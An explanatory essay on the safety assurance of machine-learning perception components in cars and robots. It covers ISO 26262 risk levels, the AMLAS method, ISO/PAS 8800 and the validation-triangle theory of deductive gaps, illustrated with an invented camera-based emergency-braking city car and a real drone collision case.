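# Assurance of machine-learning components in vehicles and robots: purpose, context and realisation

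## Safety engineering and what learned components change

Safety engineering means finding out how a machine could hurt people and making that unlikely enough. In the car industry, it developed around parts such as airbag controllers and anti-lock brakes, whose behaviour engineers had written line by line. Manufacturers now also install parts that learn their behaviour from data, mostly neural networks that pick out lanes, vehicles and people in camera images. When such a part can brake a car or move a robot near people, someone has to show with evidence that the risk is acceptable before the part goes into use, a process engineers call assurance.

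McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established safety engineering still applies to autonomous machines, but that engineers must supplement it, above all where machine learning handles perception and decision-making.

### An invented example: the city car

An imaginary small city car has one camera behind the windscreen. A neural network processes each image and outputs a box around every pedestrian it detects, with a confidence score for each box. Hand-written software applies the brakes at full force if it calculates that the car is about to hit someone in one of the boxes. A human drives the car, and the automatic braking system is meant for when she has not noticed someone stepping off the kerb. The manufacturer intends the system for city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain but not in snow.

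The detector can miss a pedestrian, so that the car does not brake. It can also mistake a shadow or a poster for a pedestrian, so that the car brakes suddenly to a stop with a van close behind it.

### From hazard to requirement

A hazard is a state of the machine that, together with unfavourable surroundings, leads to harm. If the city car brakes fully when the road ahead is empty, the braking is the hazard and the van behind is part of the surroundings. Hazards therefore depend on where a machine works. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might be physically the same in a retirement home and a factory but pose different hazards in each.

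Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. No car has zero risk, and the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), aims only to avoid "unreasonable" risk. In practice, this means judging whether the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures are applied, is still unreasonable.

It is not entirely clear who decides which risks are unreasonable. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, takes the absence of unreasonable risk to mean in practice that the residual risk is acceptable by industry standards. These two criteria can lead to different judgements about the same risk.

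NHTSA had a government research centre work through the early steps of the standard for a generic lane-centering system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts described the system and its boundaries, then identified five hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. For each hazard they set a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle, for example that it must not steer too little and drift out of its lane. They then derived safety requirements from the goals and a further analysis of possible failures. These are more specific and apply to individual parts such as the lane sensor, the control module or the power supply. Before anyone had designed an actual product, the analysis had produced 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

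### The Automotive Safety Integrity Level

Some hazards warrant more effort than others, so ISO 26262 assigns each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strictly the relevant parts must be developed. The four levels run from A (least strict) to D (most strict). A further category below A, called QM for quality management, requires no ASIL.

The level depends on three ratings. Severity is the extent of the injuries, exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability is how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. Those people include the driver, pedestrians and others near the car.

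| Class number | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
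| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Analysts then look up the level in a grid, which NHTSA reproduces from the standard's first edition. The grid covers classes from 1 upwards, and its levels match the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A likely fatal crash (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) that nobody can avert (C3) adds up to 10, so it is rated D. A deadly hazard can therefore get a low level if the situation is rare enough or a driver could easily deal with it.

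Lane centering shows how much a hazard's ASIL rating can depend on controllability. For the hazard of steering too little and leaving the lane, the analysts assigned ASIL B when the design keeps the driver engaged and ASIL D when the driver's attention may have wandered. The electronics and the road are the same in both cases, but an inattentive driver is slow to take over. One study that NHTSA cites found that disengaged drivers needed about 700 milliseconds to respond at the wheel after a warning, and others suggest that drivers need about 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

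For software, an ASIL sets how strict the development methods must be, not a measured failure rate. This assumes that people who specify, review and test more carefully will leave fewer dangerous mistakes. The assumption is reasonable for hand-written code, but it is harder to defend when the behaviour is learned rather than written.

### The V-model, verification and validation

ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference process. Engineers work down the left side of the V, refining the safety goals into system requirements and then into hardware and software requirements. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing first the parts, then the assembled system, then the vehicle. Each test checks a requirement at the same level on the left side. As the software vendor itemis explains in *ISO 26262*, the standard also requires traceability, meaning a documented chain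 from every safety goal through the requirements to the tests that check them.

Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does what people need in the real world. A product can pass verification and fail validation if the specification was wrong.

An example comes from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York. They suggest a requirement that no box around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the entire person. Measuring boxes on test images verifies the detector against this rule. But is 10% the right figure? Will a car that receives such boxes in fact stop short of the person? Measuring more boxes will not answer that. Those are questions of validation, and the answers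 depend on what the braking function is for, where the car drives and how it is built. (Machine-learning developers, unhelpfully, also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean images held back for tuning a model during training. That is neither of the two things above.)

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* that the V-model, in use for decades, is reaching its limits, and that the growing use of AI is a particular difficulty. The left side of the V assumes that engineers can refine a requirement until it is precise enough to program, which they cannot do for a requirement such as "detect pedestrians".

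### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Hawkins and colleagues count both the model, such as a neural network, and the computing hardware and software that run it as part of the component. The hardware and software matter because a network that performed well on a developer's workstation may run more slowly, or with lower-precision arithmetic, on the chip in the car.

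Training for the city car would go roughly as follows. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of street images. The network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output, start at more or less arbitrary values. A training program feeds the network images, compares its boxes with the human ones, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The developers then freeze the weights and install the network in the car, where it has to detect pedestrians on streets that were not in the images.

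This changes three things for whoever has to judge the safety of the car.

In a learned component, labelled examples partly replace the written specification. Nobody has a workable rule for what counts as a pedestrian in an image that covers a child on a scooter, a woman behind an umbrella and a man half hidden by a parked bus, so the labelled images have to convey it. McDermid and colleagues describe the objectives of such a system as "not directly defined". Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey by the same group that examined the V-model, locate the system's assumptions in the network's architecture and its training data. If the images contain no one in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap that a reviewer who reads only the requirements document will not see. People still specify a good deal in writing, such as how far ahead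 the detector must find someone and how often it may fail.

A reviewer can no longer tell from the code what the component does. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and it could be the same program whether the network detects pedestrians or cats. The difference lies in the weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. Ullrich and colleagues note that the usual methods for analysing transparent, "white-box" systems do not carry over directly. One example is branch coverage, which ISO defines as the percentage of the branches in a program that a test executes. An if-statement, for instance, has two branches. For hand-written braking logic, high coverage means that the tests have at least reached most of the cases. A typical image network contains few such branches, so one photograph of an empty road could exercise nearly all of its code. The reviewer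 would then have a coverage figure of almost 100% but learn almost nothing about how well the network detects pedestrians.

Some errors always remain in a learned component. Engineers can usually repair a bug in hand-written software once they have found it, and for small programs they can sometimes prove that a certain kind of bug is absent. But a detector that gets most images right still gets some wrong, and retraining it may fix one error and introduce another. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for today's complex AI systems, and they point out that even fine-tuning a network that has already passed its checks changes the weights and makes the earlier results obsolete. McDermid and colleagues therefore treat misclassified and missed objects as failures that the design of the whole system must handle.

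ISO 26262 offers limited help with this last kind of error. It addresses hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and a detector that misses a man in a dark coat at dusk has not malfunctioned in that sense, because every circuit works and the software runs as its developers intended. The lane-centering analysis for NHTSA excluded perception failures and poor lighting unless an electronic malfunction caused them, and the same exclusion would leave out most of the safety concerns for the city car.

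### Methods for learned components

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speed and places, in which an automated function is meant to work. The city car's ODD is city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and dry weather or rain.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given context. When it concerns safety alone, engineers call it a safety case.

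AMLAS is a procedure for building the part of the safety case that deals with a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Assurance scoping: engineers establish which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component, given the rest of the system and its surroundings.
2. Safety requirements: they translate these into terms that a model can meet and a test can check, and they validate the translation.
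3. Data management: they specify, gather and check the data for training and testing.
4. Model learning: developers train the model and test it as they go.
5. Model verification: the team checks the finished model against the safety requirements from stage 2, on data kept apart from training.
6. Model deployment: engineers integrate the model into the system and test it there.

The stages run alongside development, and a bad result in one can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the city car's detector fails on wet streets at night, the team may need to train it more, use different data, or reconsider the requirement. Each stage also produces part of the written argument.

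Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the safety requirements of the whole system as an input. The argument records as an explicit assumption that engineers have allocated these requirements correctly to the component. If that earlier work was poor, following the six stages correctly will not make up for it. The method also concentrates on models trained once, from labelled examples, before they go into use. The city car's detector fits that description, but a robot that learns by trial and error fits it less well.

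ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the counterpart of AMLAS among automotive standards. Like AMLAS, it leaves vehicle hazard analysis to others and covers requirements, data, testing and the safety argument for the AI part. It also covers measures during operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a proposal that builds on ISO/PAS 8800, describes the general effect as a shift of attention from implementation to data and tools.

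Under the older standard, ISO 26262, a manufacturer looks up the ASIL and finds a list of requirements and recommended methods. ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that no comparable list is possible for AI, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for anyone to specify in detail how to reduce the residual risk to an acceptably low level. Each project therefore has to make its own safety argument, and someone has to judge whether that argument is sound.

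## The validation triangle

Anyone who has to judge such an argument needs some idea of what it should cover. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) is an attempt to provide one. Poddey, Brade and two colleagues, all then at the car-parts supplier Bosch, wrote it with self-driving cars, passenger shuttles and mobile robots in mind. When such a machine takes over a task from a person, its developers and sellers also take over responsibility for doing it safely.

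In the validation triangle, a system is valid if it carries no unreasonable risk for its users and for society. It should also carry no unreasonable risk for the manufacturer, such as liability claims or runaway development costs, but this is a lower priority. A perfectly valid system would carry no risk at all, but such a system is unlikely to be built.

### Purpose, context and realisation

In this theory, every validation problem has three aspects. The purpose is what the thing is for, the context is the conditions and surroundings in which it must fulfil that purpose, and the realisation is whatever somebody builds to fulfil it. For instance, the purpose might be autonomous driving on a highway, the context German highways in daytime, and the realisation the technical system in the car. Poddey and colleagues draw the three as the corners of a triangle and write T, for triad, for all three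 together.

The same triangle recurs at every level of a design, from the whole vehicle down to a single part. For the imaginary city car with its one camera and its automatic brake, it might look like this:

| Level | Purpose | Context | Realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking function | Stop before hitting a pedestrian the driver has not noticed | City streets up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, dry or rain | Camera, detector, braking software, brakes |
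| Detector | Put a box around every pedestrian | Images from this camera, taken through this windscreen | A trained neural network |
| Camera | Deliver sharp, well-exposed images | Vibration, summer heat, low sun, dirt on the glass | Lens, image chip, housing |

The levels are linked. For example, the windscreen is part of how the manufacturer builds the car and also part of the detector's surroundings.

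Each corner of the triangle also depends on the other two. Take the context. A street has endlessly many properties, and which of them deserve a place in the description depends on what the engineers are building. Metal structures may matter a great deal to a car that uses radar. Heat radiation does not, unless the car carries a sensor for it or the heat could disturb some other part. The city car's camera has trouble with low sun and none with a metal gully cover. If the manufacturer swapped the camera for a radar, this would probably reverse. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, describe a radar-based emergency brake that might take a gully cover or a drinks can for a car, perhaps because its radar cannot measure how tall an object is. (Their paper dates from soon after ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011. Poddey and colleagues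 build on it, and the two papers share an author.)

The purpose changes as well. "Brake for pedestrians" is a much more demanding requirement when nobody is driving than when an attentive human is. A later choice of sensor may force engineers to revisit both the purpose and the context, so they cannot settle the purpose once and then move on to the context.

### Why nobody can write the three down completely

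Poddey and colleagues divide purpose into the aimed purpose, which is what people really expect, and the intended purpose, which is what somebody has written down. This use of "intended" comes from the safety standards and can be confusing at first, because in everyday English a person can intend something without writing it down.

The two differ because people judge cases better than they write rules. A customer who is shown a particular street scene can usually say what the car should do. But nobody can list all the scenes in advance, so the written purpose stays abstract, and readers fill in the details differently. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, work through an automated car that approaches a marked crossing where a pedestrian wants to cross. Its passengers might expect it to stop only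 if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian might expect it to slow down early and respect her right of way. If someone wants to cross just beside the markings, a developer can reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child may walk out believing that the car has to stop.

The difficulty remains. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts a "specification bottleneck" first among its challenges. It points out that a phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the environment.

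An open context is one that nobody can describe completely and that keeps changing, such as city streets. Even a perfect description of them would go out of date after the car went on sale. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of electric scooters. Nobody foresaw them, many collections of training images do not contain them, and a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Even though the detector puts a box around the rider, this mistake could be dangerous in the city car if the braking software expects everyone in a box to move at walking pace.

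Engineers have to pick a finite part of the context that they expect to matter, and they find this hard. All the practitioners interviewed for *Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study on automated driving, mentioned uncertainties in defining the context. A bad choice also makes the statistics unreliable. For example, a manufacturer may argue that a year of test drives represents city traffic because the drives had the right mix of weather, districts and hours. If the detector's errors depend mainly on what people wear, that mix is weak evidence that the drives are representative. Poddey and colleagues call this the representativeness challenge. To know whether a sample is representative, engineers must already know which properties matter, and that depends on the purpose and the realisation.

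A complex system's behaviour emerges from the way its parts interact, so the realisation is harder to assess than it looks, even though people built it and can inspect it. Suppose the city car's braking software waits until the detector has put a box around a pedestrian in eight images in a row, so that a passing shadow does not trigger the brakes. If the detector misses people in every eighth image but finds them in the rest, both parts may pass their own tests, but the car will never brake for a pedestrian.

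### The expected, the effective and the valid

Since no complete description exists, developers work with simplified ones. Poddey and colleagues call each of these a model, from a formal simulation or a written requirement to a picture in an engineer's head. They distinguish three versions of the triad.

- The expected triad (T̄) is what the developers model: the purpose as they have put it, the part of the context that they think matters, and the behaviour that they think the system will show.
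- The effective triad (T†) is what is really the case once the system exists: what it achieves, what in its surroundings affects it, and how it behaves.
- The valid triads are all the combinations that would be acceptable. They include the perfect ones (T̃), and also those whose possible losses stay below what counts as unacceptable.

Engineers can inspect and discuss only the expected triad. When someone at a design review claims that the city car stops for pedestrians, she is describing a model of the car. The real car may not stop, and even if it does, that may not be good enough.

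A thought experiment shows how validation differs from verification. In it, an all-knowing observer sorts every possible triad into valid and invalid and gives the developers an exact boundary. They then only have to check whether their system falls inside it, so validation becomes verification. No such observer exists, and even if one did, the boundary would be too intricate for anyone to handle. The boundary also moves, because what society tolerates depends on court rulings, advertising, trends, and whether a crash came from a random fault or a design mistake.

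Writing longer specifications helps up to a point, but longer specifications are also more complicated, which leaves more room for the real system to deviate from them. Poddey and colleagues therefore aim for a balance between what developers leave open and what they spell out.

### The deductive gap

Developers routinely derive one description from another: a requirement from a goal, a smaller requirement from a larger one, or code from a requirement. Each step rests on assumptions, many of them unstated. If those assumptions do not hold, the derived description differs from the original, and this difference is called the deductive gap.

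A calculation for the city car, using invented figures, shows how ordinary this is. Its developers need to know how far ahead the detector must find a pedestrian. They assume that half a second passes between the image and full braking, and that the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 7 metres before the brakes act and 12 metres while they do, so the developers round up and write that the detector must find every pedestrian 20 metres away.

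On a wet street the same brakes may slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, so it needs about 26 metres to stop. If the detector first detects someone at 20 metres, the car will still be travelling at roughly 28 km/h when it reaches her. The manufacturer intends the system to work in rain. The detector may meet its requirement in every test, because the error was made when "stop in time" was translated into "20 metres". That error affects every car of this model on every wet street, whereas a random hardware fault would occasionally affect a single car.

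Spanfelner and colleagues report a case from a 2009 German court decision. An airbag has to open in an accident, but no sensor detects an accident directly, so the designers used acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction as a substitute. A pothole produced the same acceleration and the airbag opened, which led to an accident. As far as anyone could tell, the cause was not an error in the implementation.

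Poddey and colleagues point out that each design step starts from the result of the previous one, so later steps cannot restore what an early step left out, however carefully people carry them out. Suppose the requirements for the city car cover only people on foot. Training the network skilfully cannot make up for the missing wheelchair users, and the team has to return to the step where they were left out. That is expensive late in a project, so Poddey and colleagues want a validation argument at every step.

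Testing can miss such gaps because people usually derive the tests from the same model as the design. Suppose the company paying for the city car's labels had told its staff to draw boxes around "people on foot". Wheelchair users would then have no boxes in either the training images or the test images. The test would record no error when the detector ignored a wheelchair user, and would count a false alarm when it found one. The score might be excellent, and everyone would feel safer despite the gap.

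Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much worse than an unfounded one, where evidence is missing or weak. A reviewer can notice missing evidence and ask for it, but here the evidence exists and looks good.

### Three circles

The validation triangle represents the expected, the effective and the valid as three circles, each overlapping the other two. The valid circle is at the top, with the effective at the lower left and the expected at the lower right. The valid circle has a blurred edge because nobody can say exactly where tolerable loss ends.

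A ring around the expected circle represents assumption monitors, which are measurements that show, before or after release, whether an assumption made in development still holds. The ring contains every departure from the model that at least one monitor would reveal. It lies outside the model by design, because a monitor that shared the model's mistakes could not reveal them.

The circles and the ring cut the drawing into eleven regions. Several of them describe situations that never occur in practice, or acceptable designs that nobody used. These five matter most:

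| Region | Does the system behave as expected? | Is that acceptable? | How can the developers find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | There is no problem to find |
| 2 | Yes | No | Through ordinary verification and validation |
| 4 | No | No | Through an assumption monitor |
| 5 | No | No | Only through an unacceptable loss |
| 6 | No | Yes, by luck | Tests seem to confirm the wrong model, and no monitor covers the deviation |

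Region 1 is where everyone wants to be, and the whole effort serves to enlarge it.

For region 2, suppose the city car's developers switch automatic braking off below 10 km/h to avoid false alarms in car parks. The car behaves as designed and rolls into a toddler in a driveway. Because the model describes the car's real behaviour correctly, someone who works through the model, or tests the car at 8 km/h, can find the problem before release.

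The wet-street error falls into region 4 if the developers monitor their assumption about the brakes. The car could record its deceleration whenever the driver brakes hard. Ordinary emergency stops at red lights would show values well below 8, probably long before a pedestrian came to harm. Without the monitor, the error falls into region 5. The developers would learn of it from a collision, although by their calculation the car should have stopped.

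In region 6, the system is safe by luck. Suppose that nearly everyone in the cities where the car is sold crosses at painted crossings, and that the network has learned to rely partly on the white stripes. The developers think it recognises human bodies, and test results on images from the same cities support this. The car has been safe so far, but nobody knows the real reason, and it would stop being safe in a town without painted crossings. Poddey and colleagues worry in particular about changes in what society tolerates. Such a change can make a lucky system unacceptable without anyone noticing, because the developers' model does not show that the change affects it.

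They link the misleading argument to region 6, but it seems to arise in region 5 too, since the wheelchair user whom the test ignores is in real danger from the start. In both regions, the remedy is to observe the real world, because only that can reveal such errors. Each new monitor widens the ring, allowing developers to anticipate what would otherwise have surprised them.

### The procedure

No one can check directly that the expected triad comes close enough to the effective one, or that the effective one is valid, since only the first of these is open to inspection. Poddey and colleagues therefore replace the question with one that people can answer. At each level of the design, the team assembles a package with these contents:

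1. a model of purpose, context and realisation;
2. constraints, which keep the system out of states that could lead to unacceptable losses;
3. the assumptions behind all of this;
4. monitors for the assumptions and for the constraints;
5. fallback strategies for when a monitor raises an alarm, either to recover normal operation or to reduce it, for example by a safe stop;
6. evidence-based arguments that each of these items is good enough;
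7. quality criteria that determine when an argument counts as sufficient.

Constraints and assumptions back each other up. If every assumption held, the model would be right and the system would cause no unacceptable loss. If some assumptions fail, the constraints that the system actually enforces should still prevent the worst losses.

Almost every item on the list, including a fallback strategy or a monitor, can bring in new assumptions. The team notes each new assumption, checks the whole package against it and revises whatever no longer fits. The revisions may produce further assumptions, so the team repeats the process until a complete round produces none. If the arguments then meet the quality criteria, the team works out one or more aspects in more detail, with everything else held fixed, and starts on the next package.

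When the team cannot make a package consistent or argue for it well enough, it looks for a different solution at the same level. If there is none, it moves up one level and tries again, although each move up wastes some of the validation work already done.

### One pass on the city car

Here is a much shortened pass for the top level of the city car, with the same invented figures as before.

In the model, the car should stop before hitting a pedestrian the driver has missed, in the stated streets and weather, using one camera, a detector and braking software. Under the team's two constraints, the car must not hit anyone it had room to stop for, and it must not brake fully when the road ahead is empty. The team also lists its assumptions, including that the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. It monitors this assumption with the record of hard braking described above.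 To monitor the constraints, the car also stores the images from every automatic stop so that someone can check whether a person was there.

The team now looks for evidence on the brakes and finds wet-road measurements of only 5 m/s². As a fallback, it adds a message that appears when the wipers are running and tells the driver that the system protects pedestrians only up to 40 km/h. From that speed the car can stop within 18 metres even in the wet, so a detector that works at 20 metres is enough.

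This fallback adds two assumptions: that the wipers run whenever the road is wet, and that drivers act on the message. The second round starts with these. The first is false, because a street stays wet after the rain has stopped. The team drops the fallback, which removes both assumptions, and decides that the car should always allow for a wet road. The detector must now find pedestrians at 27 metres.

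But the car will now sometimes brake almost two seconds before it would reach the person. Many people who are in a car's path two seconds before it arrives have left it by the time it does. So the team is now also assuming that braking this early will not cause too many needless stops with a van close behind. In the third round, it plans a monitor to track how often the person had already left the lane, and collects evidence from street recordings. If this round brings up nothing new and the evidence meets the criteria, the package is consistent and the team can turn to the detector.

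The detector's purpose is now to find pedestrians at 27 metres in rain under street lighting. If the team can't train a network to do this, it may try other data or another type of network. If that fails too, it has to go back and change the function itself, for example by adding a sensor or lowering the maximum speed.

### A drone that hit the wall

The procedure above is invented. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a real case, though one without any learned component. A Crazyflie, a very small open-source drone, was to fly through an apartment along the walls without touching anything. Its developers assumed that the forward sensor would detect a wall in time, that the drone's estimate of its own position would be accurate enough, and that every obstacle detected on its path would trigger an avoidance manoeuvre.

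The drone was supposed to stay at least 200 mm from the wall. It hit the wall repeatedly, although nobody found a fault in the implementation. Flight recordings showed that at one point the drone's estimated distance from the wall was 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm. The controller therefore stayed on course until the drone collided.

The position estimate was 20 mm too high, so the controller would have needed to keep at least 220 mm away by its own estimate to be sure of a true distance of 200 mm. Di Placido and colleagues suggest a similar fix, in which the controller uses an uncertainty interval and keeps further away as the error grows.

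The case fits the theory well. The drone did what its program prescribed, but one assumption was false. According to the published account, the developers discovered this through collisions, which puts the error in region 5. Comparing the estimated distance with an independent measurement would have moved it to region 4. A misleading argument could also easily have arisen, because a test that used the drone's own position estimate would have recorded a distance of 210 mm and a pass.

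Di Placido and colleagues use the term "design illusions" for continued reliance on assumptions that no longer hold, together with the false confidence this produces. They want developers to identify such failures, classify them, describe when they occur, and reuse the knowledge in later designs. They object that earlier work on deductive gaps looks for violated assumptions but does not treat them as knowledge worth keeping. This is only partly fair to Poddey and colleagues, who ask for continuous feedback from operation into the understanding of the system but do not propose a collection from which the next project could learn. Such a collection seems a useful addition, but Di Placido and colleagues have yet to formalise the concept.

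### How much the theory offers

The theory convincingly describes how careful people end up with unsafe machines, but it is less finished as a method. Poddey and colleagues include no case study and only sketch a development process, leaving its details for later. The drone and airbag examples show that the vocabulary fits real failures after the event, but not that a team following the procedure would have found the false assumption beforehand, which is what a manufacturer would want to know.

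There is also no measure of "sufficient". The model must approximate reality sufficiently, the list of assumptions must be sufficiently complete, and the arguments must meet quality criteria that have yet to be defined. The paper acknowledges that no unified theory exists for combining different kinds of evidence into one approval. Spanfelner and colleagues had earlier proposed that whoever is responsible for the system set an accepted rate of violations of each safety goal, estimate the actual rate from tests with a stated level of confidence, and compare the two. The resulting estimate is only as good as the claim that the tests cover what matters, and the later paper gives strong reasons to doubt such claims, though it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence among several. Without a number, however, two reviewers who disagree about whether an argument is sufficient have no obvious way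 to settle it.

The biggest weakness may be the stopping rule. The team stops when a round produces no new assumption, which in practice means that nobody in the room can think of one. The assumptions that nobody thinks of are the ones that lead to regions 5 and 6. The paper calls for a "conscientious process" to bring assumptions to light but does not describe it. It never claims that the procedure finds everything, which is why it requires monitoring after release and designs with some margin. According to the paper, neither ISO 26262 nor the draft standard of the time for hazards without a fault supported all of this work.

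The theory has had modest influence since 2019. Stellet, Brade and colleagues (2019), largely the same authors, presented a compact version, *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem*, at that year's IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. It describes gaps between required, specified and implemented behaviour. Di Placido and colleagues discuss this shorter version. A paper from a publicly funded German research project, *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022), lists it among its references. Abrecht and colleagues make the most substantial use of it, adopting the three circles but not the procedure, but they also worked at Bosch.

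### Learned components as an extension

Poddey and colleagues mention machine learning only once in their main text, in a list of topics that validation has to cover. They add in a footnote that models generalised from observations have a gap comparable to the one in models derived by reasoning. Training a network on images generalises in this way, so the theory can cover it, but other authors work out how.

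Spanfelner and colleagues had gone further years earlier. They described "underspecified models", where developers know that a relation exists (between images and obstacles, say) but have only samples of it. The developers choose a general type of function and adjust its parameters until it fits. They can choose the wrong type without noticing. A straight line may closely fit a handful of points from a wave, but no choice of parameters will turn the line into a wave. Ordinary tests of the parts miss this, much as code coverage does. In their example, testing every neuron of an untrained network proves only that each neuron works correctly.

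The samples cannot replace the missing specification either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a specification can apply to infinitely many cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases it contains.

Abrecht and colleagues apply the three circles to neural networks. Data replace much of the written specification but can only partly represent the context, so the specification differs from the intention. The trained network can differ from it too, and two networks with the same score may have entirely different weaknesses. Testing also relies on data, so it cannot reveal all of these problems.

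Related work describes much the same gap under another name. Hawkins and colleagues, in their AMLAS guidance, call the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements a "semantic gap", and they attribute it to the transfer of complex perception and decisions from an accountable human to the component. *Safe AI* (2022) uses the term similarly and adds that some of what the human contributed, such as intuition or ethical judgement, cannot be specified at all. (Poddey and colleagues keep "semantic gap" for gaps that arise when people rephrase written descriptions, so a reader who moves between these works has to be careful.)

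The list of assumptions does not carry over easily to learned components. Engineers who calculate a braking distance can ask one another what they assumed. The network that relies on white stripes also depends on something that may not hold, but no engineer assumed it, so they will not uncover it by asking one another. For a learned component, the most important part of the procedure therefore has to work on behaviour that nobody chose.

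One way to avoid this problem is to start from the other parts of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to automatically compute the weakest assumption about a network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe. Proving that the network satisfies this assumption is not feasible, but a monitor can check the outputs against it while the system runs. In the city car, such a monitor might catch boxes that move in ways no pedestrian could, but it would probably not catch the network's failure to draw a box around a pedestrian at all.

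## Purpose: from vehicle hazards to requirements on the learned component

The people who train the city car's detector can make little use of the instruction "stop before hitting a pedestrian". Their network turns images into bounding boxes, and they need to know how often it is allowed to miss a pedestrian, at what distance and in what light. Safety engineers derive these figures from a hazard in several steps, and each step can introduce a deductive gap.

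### From the hazard to the detector

For the city car, the steps might come out like this:

| Step | Missed pedestrian | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for someone the driver has overlooked | The car brakes fully on an empty road |
| Safety goal | Do not hit anyone the car had room to stop for | Do not brake fully when the road ahead is empty |
| System requirement | Decide to brake while the pedestrian is at least 27 metres away | Brake only for a person in the car's path |
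| Requirement on the detector | Report every pedestrian in or near the car's path, in the correct position | Report no pedestrian where there is none |
| Measurable requirement | A maximum rate of misses, for stated distances and conditions | A maximum rate of false boxes |

The last two rows correspond to the first two stages of AMLAS. The requirements that engineers allocate to the component in stage 1 do not mention machine learning. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from it. A laser scanner with hand-written software could, in principle, also meet this requirement.

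The requirements on the learned component depend on the rest of the system. If a radar can also detect pedestrians, the requirements on the camera's detector may be less strict. The same may be true if a human can intervene, but engineers then have to allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too readily on a machine. The city car's driver may pay less attention because the car can brake by itself.

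In stage 2, the engineers restate the requirement in terms of pixels, box sizes and error rates, and they have to keep track of which errors are dangerous. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph, but a single accuracy figure would count both errors equally. The engineers also analyse how the model's outputs could fail and report new findings to the people doing the vehicle's hazard analysis, who may have to change a risk rating.

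### Requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 applies at the same point. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, the specification tailors the ISO 26262 development cycle by allocating AI-related safety requirements to an "AI system", which contains one or more AI components.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) say that developers should derive the detailed requirements from the allocated requirements, the component's functional requirements, the definition of its possible inputs, desirable properties (such as robustness), safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation.

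One example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module has to determine whether the car is on a suitable road, and it might mistake a road beside the motorway for the motorway. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, the team still had to examine the residual risk, because the hazard's severity (S2) and controllability (C2) were both above zero. A team that wrote safety requirements only for parts with an ASIL would have written none for this module.

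Abbaspour and colleagues arrive at nine requirements. One is that the module must be right in at least 99% of its classifications, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is that it must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, the module makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours at the minimum rate. The 99% threshold would then allow 1,800 errors, although the same requirement allows only one. The conflict is not serious in a proof of concept, but it shows how easy it is to specify a plausible percentage without defining what is being counted.

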